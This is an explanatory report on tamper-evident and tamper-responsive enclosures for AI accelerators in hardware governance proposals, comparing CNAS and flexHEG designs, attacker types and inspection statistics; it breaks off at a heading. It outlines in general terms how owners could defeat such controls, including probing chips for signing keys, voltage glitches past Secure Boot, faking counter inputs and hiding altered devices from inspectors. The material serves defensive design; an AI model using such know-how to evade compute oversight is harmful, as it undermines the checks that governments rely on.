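# Secure Enclosures for AI Chips in Hardware Governance Proposals

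## What is a secure enclosure, and why would an AI chip need one?

A secure enclosure is a physical housing around one or more chips that reveals, resists or reacts to attempts to get inside. Banks have long used such housings for the small computers that handle customers' PINs. Since 2023, researchers in AI governance have proposed using them for accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do most of the computation in training and running AI models.

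An AI chip would need a secure enclosure because its owner has a motive to tamper with it. A government might want AI chips to record how much computation they do, or to stop working without a licence. Designers can build the circuits for either into the chip, but the chip sits in a building that belongs to the party being regulated. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson (2020) notes that an attacker can change the software on a computer that cannot resist physical tampering. He adds that data centres rely on barriers, sensors and alarms to prevent this. Those protections belong to the owner, so they don't stop the owner from opening the case.

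Much of the circuitry for governing chips is already in wide use, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. iPhones use it to block unauthorised applications, Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and multiplayer games use it to prevent cheating. These uses differ somewhat from governing AI chips. Google is checking chips in its own buildings, and gamers who cheat rarely have a laboratory for attacking the hardware. CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which discusses chips that operate only under licence, says they would need to withstand physical attacks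 by well-resourced actors, potentially including states.

### A signed report, step by step

Suppose a treaty caps the computation that anyone may put into training a single model. Somebody has to do the counting. Within one country a cloud provider might do it, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that between rival states there may be nobody whom all sides would trust with so close a view of their AI programmes. So the accelerator itself does the counting. In the simplest version:

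1. The accelerator powers up and loads its firmware, the code that runs a device's low-level functions. A check called Secure Boot lets the firmware run only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature.
2. While the accelerator works, a counter tallies its operations.
3. At the end of the month the firmware writes the total into a short report, with the chip's identity and the date, and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip.
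4. The owner passes the report to an auditor, who checks the signature against a matching public key.

This kind of signed statement is called an attestation when hardware makes it about its own identity, state or past work. The auditor learns the total but nothing about the model. If anyone changes a digit in transit, the signature check fails.

The signature is strong, but it proves only that someone who held the key signed these exact figures. The total is reliable only if the key has stayed in the chip, the counter and its firmware are the ones the manufacturer approved, and the signals that reached the counter matched the work the accelerator did. An owner with a well-equipped workshop can attack any of these conditions.

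When the chip signs a report, its secret key passes along internal wires. Someone who opens the package can place fine needles on those wires, and Anderson writes that for the common cryptographic algorithms, a recording from a single line of the chip's internal bus can be enough to reconstruct the key. A key stored for a long time can also leave traces in memory. One bank security module had used the same master keys for years, and when it powered up, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took the values of the old key. An owner who has the key can produce reports without the accelerator, using an ordinary laptop to sign whatever total the treaty allows, and the reports will pass the auditor's check every time.

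To alter the counter, the owner has to get different firmware past Secure Boot. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common method, a voltage glitch, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment of the signature check. On a device without protection against glitches, the check can wrongly pass. From then on, the chip uses its genuine key to sign counts that omit half the work. Designers can make this attack harder by repeating the check and comparing the results.

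The owner can also falsify the data the counter receives, without tampering with the key or the counter. Some designs would put the counting on a separate component that plugs into the same machine and reads the accelerator's memory over a standard connector. Those readings pass through several other parts, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated actor may be able to fake them. The counter would then put a genuine signature on a false total, even though it was working correctly.

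Most of this tampering begins with someone bringing a needle, a wire or a soldering iron to the chip or its board. If the key, the counter and the connections between them are all inside an enclosure, the owner has to get through its wall before touching any of them. The wall can slow the owner down, show signs of the attempt or trigger a reaction. Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption or a signature, because the owner can read and change anything outside. The power cable is harder to protect because it has to pass through the wall and can carry a glitch inside, so a good enclosure also needs some defence there. An enclosure does not stop an attacker from exploiting a firmware flaw over the network.

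Chip makers already sell a partial solution, the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what is running. An auditor can use a TEE to get a signed record of the software and data used in a training run. But according to Petrie and Aarne, as of April 2025 Nvidia did not claim that the TEE on its GPUs was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. A secure enclosure is meant to add physical protection for the key, which the TEE already shields from other software.

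### Evident, resistant, responsive

Physical protection can be tamper-evident, tamper-resistant or tamper-responsive. Tamper-evident protection leaves traces that a later inspection can find, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, which is easy to tear but hard to put back. Tamper-resistant protection makes entry slow and expensive, as a safe bolted to the floor does. Tamper-responsive protection detects an intrusion and reacts immediately. For example, the cases in which security firms carry banknotes stain the money with dye if a thief forces the lid. An accelerator's enclosure could respond by erasing the accelerator's keys or destroying a circuit it needs.

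One housing can do all of this at once, and people in the field use the terms loosely. Anderson, for instance, calls a device tamper-resistant if an attacker cannot readily extract the key from it, whatever the means, and most of the high-end devices he describes as tamper-resistant are responsive. The idea of reacting to an attack is much older than AI chips. Navies weighted their codebooks so that crews could throw them overboard before capture, and opening the case of some mechanical cipher machines erased the key settings.

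Several proposals use a stronger term, "tamper-proof". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a "tamper-proof" enclosure, and CNAS envisions full "tamper-proofing" in later generations of chips. The term describes a goal, because an evaluator can measure how long a known attack takes or whether the sensors detect a drill, but no test can show that no attack exists. In the mid-1980s, IBM wound loops of fine wire around a security device and set them in epoxy, expecting that any cutting would break the wire and erase the keys. Anderson reports that in 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and careful masking to expose a live, battery-powered chip in a commercial product, which showed that an attacker with decent laboratory technique can get past wires in epoxy.

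The proposals support the more modest reading. In the same month as the paper proposing a tamper-proof housing, Petrie and Aarne judged that nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current enclosures. CNAS defines a tamper-proof enclosure as one that prevents anyone from modifying the chip without compromising its operation, which nearly describes a tamper-responsive enclosure.

### Verification and enforcement

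The signed report is used for verification, which means showing others that past or present use of the chip followed the rules. Enforcement means that the hardware itself prevents what the rules forbid. CNAS gives the example of an operating licence, where a security module lets the chip work only with a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the chip has been smuggled, or its owner declines a required check, the key is not renewed and the chip stops working.

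A false report is useful to the owner only while the auditor believes it. Once an inspector finds a broken seal and throws out every report from that machine, the owner has gained nothing by tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. That condition is reasonable because frontier training takes a great many accelerators, and a handful of compromised ones would not help an owner much. CNAS adds that someone must be able to inspect the hardware occasionally. The frequency of inspections matters because an owner who extracts a key the day after one inspection can forge reports until the next.

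A seal that only reveals tampering does little to enforce rules about a chip's future use. If the owner breaks in and removes the licence check, the accelerator will run without limits. Inspectors would see the damage, but the owner may already have expelled them. A guarantee about later use therefore requires an enclosure that reacts to tampering. Petrie and Aarne specify that the reaction must permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the rules or extract the secret keys.

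Erasing a chip's keys does not necessarily disable it. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, tampering wipes all secrets, including the key that signs the chip's reports, but destroying the chip itself is optional. Without its signing key, the chip can no longer produce a report that anyone will believe, which is enough for verification. However, it can still train models unless the design also makes it depend on some other secret.

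False alarms do more harm when an enclosure reacts to tampering by disabling the chip than when it only shows evidence of tampering. A technician who accidentally scratches a seal causes an extra inspection, while a disabling device that goes off by mistake means the loss of one or more accelerators. Where the parties want only verification, this is a fair reason to settle for evidence.

### The bank's sealed coprocessor

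These designs are modeled on the hardware security module, a small computer with its own encryption circuits in a robust metal case, which banks adopted to protect PINs from outsiders and their own staff. In early modules, Anderson explains, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the case erased the keys. Such devices can be certified under FIPS 140, a United States government standard with four levels. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer on the current version, describes the physical requirements for each level. Level 1 requires only production-grade components with a standard protective coating. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at its removable covers and doors, and level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. IBM's 4758, the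 leading commercial module of the early 2000s, was the first product to reach level 4.

A level 4 certificate records that an independent, accredited laboratory tested one module against that list of requirements. It includes no estimate of the time or money a break-in would take. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the current standard from the US standards institute, calls the levels "qualitative" and warns that conformance is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure. It describes the aim of secure system design as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and the information at stake is sensitive but unclassified. A state that wanted to escape an AI treaty might expect to gain much more than a thief of PINs.

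Within those limits, a level 4 rating is some evidence that a device's hardware is hard to attack. Anderson reports that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack, but that he and his students put a lot of effort into the 4758, a level 4 device, between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. He and a colleague, Mike Bond, did find that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of commands, which the housing could not prevent.

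Very few products have reached level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. One IBM device, the 4770, holds its rating under the previous version of the standard. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives that validation a sunset date of 21 September 2026, when NIST had planned to move the remaining certificates of that generation to a historical list. Anyone now seeking a level 4 certificate for an accelerator housing would have to meet the newer version.

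Even then, the certificate would cover only part of what the governance proposals need. The tamper response in AMD's summary is the immediate erasure of unprotected keys and similar secrets. The summary does not include permanent disablement, which enforcement depends on. IBM still builds it into the 4770, a card that destroys its secrets and becomes permanently inoperable when its sensors detect tampering. However, the 4770 is small and draws at most 23.44 watts, while a single Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts.

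## Which proposals call for enclosures, and what does each ask for?

The most detailed designs for enclosing AI chips come from a group of papers on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), published in 2024 and 2025. A flexHEG combines an updateable rule-checking processor with a secure enclosure. CNAS had already included enclosures in its plan for governable chips. Other proposals rely on firmware, or ask for protection against tampering without specifying what kind.

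In August 2024, the flexHEG designers wanted a housing that would destroy the chip if anyone broke in. By April 2025, they wanted to begin with the less demanding protection of seals, locks and cameras, and they expected to need inspectors.

### Firmware first, housings later

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed an early scheme for verifying rules about large AI training runs, which depended on keeping the owner out of the hardware. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the system takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments. The hardware stores a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. At an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, together with the code and training data that led from one to the next. An owner who could rewrite the stored fingerprints could pass off the history of a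 different, permitted run as the real one. Petrie and Aarne's account calls for secure storage for the fingerprints but doesn't specify a particular enclosure.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, calls for an enclosure as part of a broader plan. CNAS released it in January 2024 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. The plan's immediate purpose was to help enforce American export controls. Smugglers were already getting AI chips past the controls, and broad restrictions cost American firms sales. If a chip could restrict its own use, the government could aim its rules at particular users instead of whole countries.

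CNAS proposed introducing protections in stages. Chip makers would first use firmware to add an early form of the operating licence to chips already bound for places where smuggling was likely. They would then make the devices tamper-evident for places open to occasional inspection. In later generations, they would work toward tamper-proofing to reduce the need for inspections. Each stage could be useful while engineers worked on the next.

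The plan treats inspectors and housings as partial substitutes. A housing that nobody can defeat would eliminate the inspection visits that a seal requires, but it would be much harder to engineer.

CNAS expects chip companies to do most of the research because the mechanisms have to work in the chips they sell. It suggests that academic and commercial hardware security laboratories could instead develop the enclosures, and that the whole industry could share this work. CNAS wants NIST to help arrange the funding and to publish technical standards and reference designs.

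The plan would also give companies a reason to install the resulting protections. The Department of Commerce would grant export licences for different destinations according to a device's security features, so a better-protected chip could reach more customers. CNAS also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of existing AI chips. In December, CNAS (2024) named the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and NIST among the bodies that could fund hardware security research. It also suggested exempting exported hardware from new restrictions if it had an agreed set of features. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues still found no applicable standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips.

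Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, also published a working paper in January 2024 on mechanisms that might exempt chips from export controls. One of its ideas, called Fixed Set, limits a training run to a certain number of GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar mechanism in which only chosen GPUs can decrypt the data exchanged during the run. An owner who extracted the keys from one of these GPUs could decrypt the same data on other hardware, so the limit is only as strong as the physical protection around the keys.

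The quickest proposal to implement requires no new hardware. James Petrie, later the first author of the flexHEG papers, proposed a design for offline licensing in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (April 2024). A firmware update could add the licence check to existing chips, perhaps within a year, if they had a few fairly common security features. The design relies on the chip's existing physical security, so a voltage glitch could defeat it on some chips.

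### The memo's demand: no way in without destroying the chip

The first flexHEG document, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set a much higher standard. This short memo from August 2024 names no authors, but Petrie and colleagues credit the original concept to David Dalrymple, then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the British government. The memo invited other researchers to take up the work and offered its ideas and wording to potential funders.

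The memo required that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. It also required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without making the device permanently inoperable, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering.

The standard was this strict because a fine or sanction after the fact would achieve little if one forbidden training run could lead to a catastrophe. Governments would also hesitate to restrain their own companies if they suspected a rival of breaking the rules. The memo therefore called for hardware that would make cheating technically impossible and let every government know that it was.

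To meet this standard, the accelerator would share a securely assembled chassis with a separate processor that checks its work. A wire mesh of the kind used in bank modules, or a radio sensor, would detect an intrusion. The chip would then disable itself permanently. In the memo's example, it would do this with nanothermite, a reactive material that releases intense heat when ignited.

The memo also considers an owner who waits for the enclosure's power to run out before opening it. The enclosure could carry batteries, and shippers could keep it powered in transit, much as they keep food refrigerated. As a last resort, the circuit that holds back the ignition could need electricity to work, so that losing power would set off the nanothermite.

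According to the memo, all this engineering would allow governance with very little intrusion. If every chip enforced the rules locally, there would be no need for a central register of chips, a way to locate them, or even human inspections. That could matter to a state that would never let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The memo did not cover the security of the assembly chain, including how to find and inspect chip factories and how to trace components moving between them. An enclosure cannot protect against changes made to a chip before it is enclosed, and it would shield those changes from later inspection.

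### The interim report's standard design

The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 23 August 2024) turned the memo's requirements into a specific design. Its four authors included Aarne, of IAPS, and Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, both of ARIA. Each accelerator would have its own tamper-proof enclosure, which would also contain all its memory and the processor that checks the rules. The report calls this processor the secure processor, and the 2025 papers call it the Guarantee Processor. It would sit between the accelerator and everything outside the enclosure, so that it could read, encrypt or block data going in and out.

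If anyone attempted to tamper with the enclosure, the system would wipe the secrets on both chips and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

With one enclosure per accelerator, technicians could swap out a faulty accelerator much as they do now, and someone who defeated an enclosure would gain only one GPU. The designers also preferred a separate processor because outsiders could audit it without having to trust the rest of a secret chip design. However, a thief in the supply chain might steal accelerators before anyone had added the processor. The designers therefore suggested pairing the chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator would not run without the processor.

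A housing that can destroy its contents also endangers an honest owner, because an attacker who learned to trigger the response in many machines at once could wreck a data centre without entering it. Petrie and colleagues therefore required that nobody be able to trigger it maliciously at scale. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues went further and completely separated the tamper detection and response from the Guarantee Processor, so that no remote command could reach them.

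The interim report gave several alternatives to this arrangement:

- The manufacturer could build the secure processor into the accelerator and put a chip-sized enclosure around it.
- A server-sized enclosure could protect a cluster of GPUs, with the governance functions running on its network switches or controller processors.
- New firmware could add the functions to existing accelerators, with an enclosure fitted in an additional assembly step.
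- A bolt-on device could watch power use and other broad measures.

The designers chose a tamper-responsive enclosure for every accelerator because it would work even where inspections were not feasible, though they said other settings might need less protection. In a footnote, Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that self-destruction might be unnecessary if inspectors could detect misuse afterwards. They also suggested that Nvidia's H100 GPUs might be made tamper-evident after manufacture.

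Their definition of success was also less strict than the memo's. Ideally, nobody could get around the system even with physical access. A "somewhat easier goal" was to make each break-in too expensive to be worthwhile, and random inspections could provide extra assurance. So the parts of the later approach were already there in August 2024, but as exceptions and additions to a self-disabling design.

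Alongside the report, a separate effort was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. It was meant as a starting point for other researchers and was not intended to meet all the security requirements.

### Why the designers settled for less

In April 2025 the flexHEG project produced a three-part series that ARIA had commissioned: an overview, a technical paper by Petrie and Aarne, and a paper on international agreements. The overview, by the same four people as the interim report, has an appendix explaining why they moved away from what they call the original vision. In that vision, each device would automatically enforce an agreed set of rules, with flawless software and a housing that nobody could penetrate. No authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was.

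Petrie and colleagues give two main reasons why this probably cannot be done, at least at first. One is that some rules depend on facts a chip cannot observe. For example, when someone uses a model to search for weaknesses in a computer system, the chip cannot detect whether that person means to repair or exploit them. If the device cannot settle such questions alone, some information has to go to an authority.

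The other reason is that governments could do without outside checks only if they trusted the rule-checking, the update process and the physical protection to be essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues think nobody could justify that trust before the technology had been widely used. They conclude that early versions will probably need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would also need a register of owners and locations to know where to go. The memo had hoped to avoid both the inspections and the register.

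A better enclosure would not fully answer this argument, because the argument applies to any security system with no record in the field. But the designers had also become less confident in the enclosure itself. In the interim report, they said it was unclear whether state attackers could compromise the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought these attackers likely could. They now asked only that getting around the system not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances.

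Binding rules also looked less attractive for political reasons. States might see rules enforced inside their own chips as a violation of their sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave any agreement by making accelerators without the mechanism. Even a perfect self-disabling enclosure could not prevent this, because it affects only the chip inside it.

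They therefore made disablement optional, for parties that want the hardware to go on enforcing a rule after its owner has openly rejected it.

The change does not resolve the memo's original worry. Inspectors can tell from a broken seal that somebody has cheated, but by then the forbidden model may be finished. Petrie and colleagues answer this with a simple game-theory model in which a state that breaks an agreement gains an advantage until the others notice. The agreement is stable if they notice soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less. This assumes that states see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in developing AI without coordination, and that they value winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

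In a rough calculation, the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. With a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is nearly the same as keeping the agreement. But if a leader valued dominance at three times the status quo, cheating would have a higher expected value than keeping the agreement even with a 40% chance of winning. The case for relying on seals and inspections therefore depends on detecting cheating quickly and on leaders not valuing victory too highly.

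It also depends on covering enough machines. A developer can prove that it has not trained a forbidden model by accounting for everything its data centres did and showing that the total matches their capacity. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, a term they take from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a then-forthcoming paper by Baker and colleagues. If only half the accelerators had seals, the forbidden run could have taken place on the other half.

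### What the 2025 papers ask for

The technical paper outlines a research programme whose first project is a tamper-evident enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe it as a best-effort solution that people could add to existing data centres, ideally within one to three years. To save time, the team would rely as little as possible on unproven technology.

The project would start with a study of how AI data centres work now, including their physical security and how often technicians need access to the machines. The team would then look at seals, locks and camera systems, including methods that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. Many data centres already have cameras running around the clock. Petrie and Aarne warn that people have reportedly defeated some of the older seals, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

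The request covers maintenance because a repair gives the owner a good excuse to open the enclosure. The team would have to reduce repairs or set rules for access, so that nobody could pass off tampering as routine work. Petrie and Aarne want the design tested in conditions close to a real data centre's, ideally with outside specialists trying to break it. The project should show that the design is secure and does not disrupt operations too much.

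They give stronger protection a lower priority because they expect industry to develop tamper-resistant hardware anyway, to stop thieves from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Building tamper-responsive enclosures that could withstand a state acting openly could become a separate project if a promising approach appeared. Governments might be better placed to judge its prospects, because some have access to classified work on hardware security.

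The emphasis on existing data centres also reflects the long life of the hardware. Even if manufacturers built the protection into new accelerators, older ones without it would remain useful for years. Retrofitting, or adding protection to existing accelerators, could protect these sooner. It could also cover accelerators in countries that export controls bar from buying the newest chips. However, an added processor is easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than one built into the same chip. An enclosure retrofitted around both is one possible defence.

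The interim report concentrated on one accelerator per enclosure, but Petrie and Aarne leave open whether the enclosure should surround a chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or an entire data centre. A chip-sized enclosure can be added early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment to reach the circuits inside. A larger enclosure is probably quicker to design because it does not have to fit a particular accelerator so closely, especially if it has the standard dimensions of a tray or rack. But it has more surface to defend, and one successful break-in exposes every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest using both, so that the larger enclosure makes it harder to bring tools near a protected chip.

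The self-disabling enclosure is a long-term aim. Petrie and colleagues imagine that the first systems would come from companies protecting their models and governments enforcing export controls. These systems might be physically protected only by locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. A machine that detected an intruder could wipe the code it needs to start up, as a makeshift way of disabling itself. Governments might then require the technology in certain data centres, and later agree to use it internationally. Custom enclosures would follow once early use had exposed the flaws.

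A tamper response could also have a use largely unrelated to restraining the owner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that export rules might require one in case an untrusted government seized the chips. The owner would then want the enclosure to work, since it would protect the company's property.

In May 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* made a broader case for chips that operate only under licence. It argued that such chips would help developers and countries trust that others were following the same safety standards, making cooperation more attractive. It left the necessary anti-tamper techniques to further research.

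These proposals come from a small group of people. Aarne worked on the CNAS report, the interim report and both of the 2025 papers discussed here, and Kulp commented on the flexHEG papers. CNAS and the 2025 series both recommend tamper evidence as an early step, but their agreement counts for less than it would if they came from separate groups.

The table compares the proposals that settle on a form of protection, along with the two firmware designs that do without a housing.

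| Proposal | Date | Enclosure boundary | Kind of protection | Response to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, first stage | January 2024 | None | Firmware licence | None from a housing |
| CNAS, next stage | January 2024 | Chip or device | Tamper-evident | Leaves traces for inspectors |
| CNAS, later chips | January 2024 | Chip | "Tamper-proof" as a goal | Compromises the chip's operation |
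| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* | April 2024 | None | Firmware licence and the chip's existing security features | None from a housing |
| *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the memo | August 2024 | Chassis around the accelerator and secure processor | Tamper-responsive | Permanently disables the chip |
| Petrie and colleagues, interim report | August 2024 | One accelerator with its memory and secure processor | Tamper-responsive | Wipes secrets and permanently disables the accelerator |
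| Petrie and colleagues, overview | April 2025 | One accelerator or several | Tamper-responsive; perhaps only locks, seals, sensors and cameras at first | Wipes secrets; disablement optional |
| Petrie and Aarne, first project | April 2025 | Open, from a chip to a data centre | Tamper-evident | Leaves traces for inspectors |
| Petrie and Aarne, for enforcement | April 2025 | Open, from a chip to a data centre | Tamper-responsive | Permanently disables the accelerator |

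## Whom is the enclosure meant to stop?

The main attacker is the accelerator's owner, who could gain large commercial or military advantages by getting around a rule unnoticed, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on a chip, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation.

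A seal can deter owners who would cheat secretly, but not those who would cheat openly. A covert adversary, such as a company that sends its regulator false totals, will cheat only if the cheating is likely to go undetected. An overt adversary, such as a government that expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden training run, does not care about being seen.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, takes its account of deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. Covert attackers are much cheaper to defend against than overt ones because a single failure exposes them, while overt attackers can keep trying after repeated failures.

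CNAS distinguishes three settings for its mechanisms, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The names suggest that owners have little reason to cheat in the first, would cheat secretly in the second and would cheat openly in the third. The tamper-evident devices in its plan, meant for places open to inspection, would suit owners who cheat in secret. CNAS expects the mechanisms to need substantial testing before anyone relies on them in more hostile settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China. It also wants the Department of Commerce to work with the intelligence agencies to identify the likely attackers in each export market before deciding which security features to require there.

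### From a few employees to a whole state

Petrie and Aarne describe four situations in which someone might attack a flexHEG: domestic regulation, treaty verification, treaty enforcement, and theft of a company's models. The reports on export controls cover another attacker, the smuggler or the buyer who obtains chips under false pretences. The table compares all five cases.

| Attacker | Who holds the hardware | People involved | Devices the attacker must alter | Does detection deter? | Enclosure needed |
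|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer under domestic rules | The developer or its cloud provider | A few trusted employees | A small, well-chosen subset | Yes | Tamper-evident |
| State secretly breaking a treaty | The state or companies under its control | Possibly hundreds | Many for a large training run, few for smaller violations | Yes | Tamper-evident |
| State openly breaking a treaty | The state or companies under its control | Possibly thousands | Thousands or even millions | No | Tamper-responsive, disabling the accelerator |
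| Thief of model weights | The AI company or its cloud provider | As few as one employee | One | Only if it comes before the theft | Tamper-responsive, erasing secrets |
| Smuggler or diverted buyer | The buyer, out of inspectors' reach | Depends on the operation | Every accelerator the buyer wants to run | Hardly | Tamper-responsive, protecting an operating licence |

The enclosures listed for the developer and the two states follow the distinction Petrie and Aarne draw between verification and enforcement. Those listed for the thief and the smuggler are inferred from what those attackers want.

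A company that cheats its regulator has to worry about whistleblowers, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to involve few people, though they note that dozens of employees took part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company would prefer attacks that it could explain away. It might pay for information about a firmware flaw, so that a false report would look like a bug, or alter a few accelerators and report them lost when an inspector asked to see them. If it rents its accelerators from a cloud provider, it may have no physical access to them and would then have to attack through software, which an enclosure does not prevent.

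A state has much more expertise than the company and can keep a larger operation secret. But while it still wants the benefits of a treaty, it has the same reason to avoid leaving traces. Once it openly rejects the treaty, secrecy no longer limits how many people it can assign to the problem. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts searching for flaws, then applying whatever works across the country's accelerators.

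Of the attackers considered here, the thief is the only one the owner also wants to stop. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to guard the machines that run it, so the enclosure adds to its existing protections.

A seal is of little use against smugglers, because an inspector can check it only after finding the chip, and by then already knows that the chip is in the wrong hands. CNAS (2024) noted that buyers can evade export controls through shell companies, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that economic and strategic pressures often put powerful chips in places with little oversight. An operating licence could restrain these buyers, with an enclosure to protect the licence check.

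*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides attackers by their abilities. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle address. Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries could also use commercial equipment to infer a key from a chip's power use, or to disturb its voltage during a check. States could open chips in specialist laboratories, probe their wires and edit their circuits. For companies and non-state groups, Ansari wants circumvention to cost more than compliance. For states, he recommends tamper evidence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

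This division does not account for the fact that the same state, with the same laboratories, may be a covert adversary one year and an overt one the next. Ansari argues that if a treaty member attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that others can find. That is a good reason to choose seals while the state remains in the treaty, but such evidence does not protect the other members once the state leaves.

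### What random inspections can find

Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators in tamper-evident enclosures and has secretly altered 1,000 of them. Inspectors choose 300 at random and examine them so carefully that they never miss an alteration. Each accelerator they choose has a 99% chance of being untouched. The chance that all 300 are untouched is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching the state. If a fraction f of the devices has been altered and inspectors examine n of them, the formula is:

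chance of finding at least one altered device = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the state has altered only 10 accelerators, the same 300 inspections have about a 3% chance of finding one. To reach 95%, the inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 different accelerators, more than a quarter of the total.

To deter cheating when the chance of detection is 95%, the state's loss from getting caught needs to be only slightly larger than its potential gain. When the chance is 3%, the loss needs to be about 34 times the gain.

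Inspections are likely to catch a large secret training run. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 over 56 days. A state that altered 2,048 of its 100,000 accelerators for a secret run of that size would have a 99.8% chance of being caught in one round of 300 inspections. If it used only 200 accelerators, one round would have a 45% chance of exposing the run. But at the same speed per accelerator, the run would take more than a year and a half, so inspectors who came every month would have about 19 chances to catch it.

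Real inspectors will miss some alterations. If they notice only half of the altered devices they examine, their chance of catching the state with 1,000 altered accelerators falls from 95% to about 78%. They can make up for this by examining more devices, as long as the misses are random.

Repeated inspections may not be enough to catch a state that tampers with enclosures. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that attackers can practise in secret on replicas and use only the techniques that prove reliable. One such technique might defeat every inspection. If there is a 50% chance that the state has one, the chance of catching the state is about 48%, and more inspections of the same kind cannot raise it above 50%. Inspectors therefore need several different methods, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them every time.

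The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors choose from a complete list. If the owner can report the 1,000 altered accelerators as broken and remove them from the building, the inspectors will examine only honest machines. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the flexHEG paper on international agreements, propose several protections against this, besides the register of owners and locations:

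- Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.
- Each device would log when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps.
- Tamper-resistant cameras would watch the machines between visits, without revealing what they were computing.

Accidental damage is harder to deal with because it can look like tampering. Suppose ordinary handling breaks the seals on 1% of honest accelerators. A sample of 300 would then include about three with accidentally broken seals, as many as inspectors would expect to find if 1,000 machines had been altered. A cheating state could blame broken seals on careless technicians, and an honest one might face accusations it could not disprove. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that deniable faults weaken deterrence, and that an agreement would collapse if one side treated every fault as a violation. It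 recommends measuring how often false alarms normally occur before relying on the system. The parties would also agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly, with each step requiring more disclosure until they could attribute it to error or malice.

Inspections can expose a secret scheme, and so can the people involved in it. If each participant had a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the overall chance of exposure would be 11% with a dozen participants and 95% with 300. A state can screen its staff, so the risk per person may be much lower. Still, Aarne and Petrie expect rival intelligence agencies to look for such operations, for example by watching for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly suggests they have joined a secret project.

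### When one device is enough

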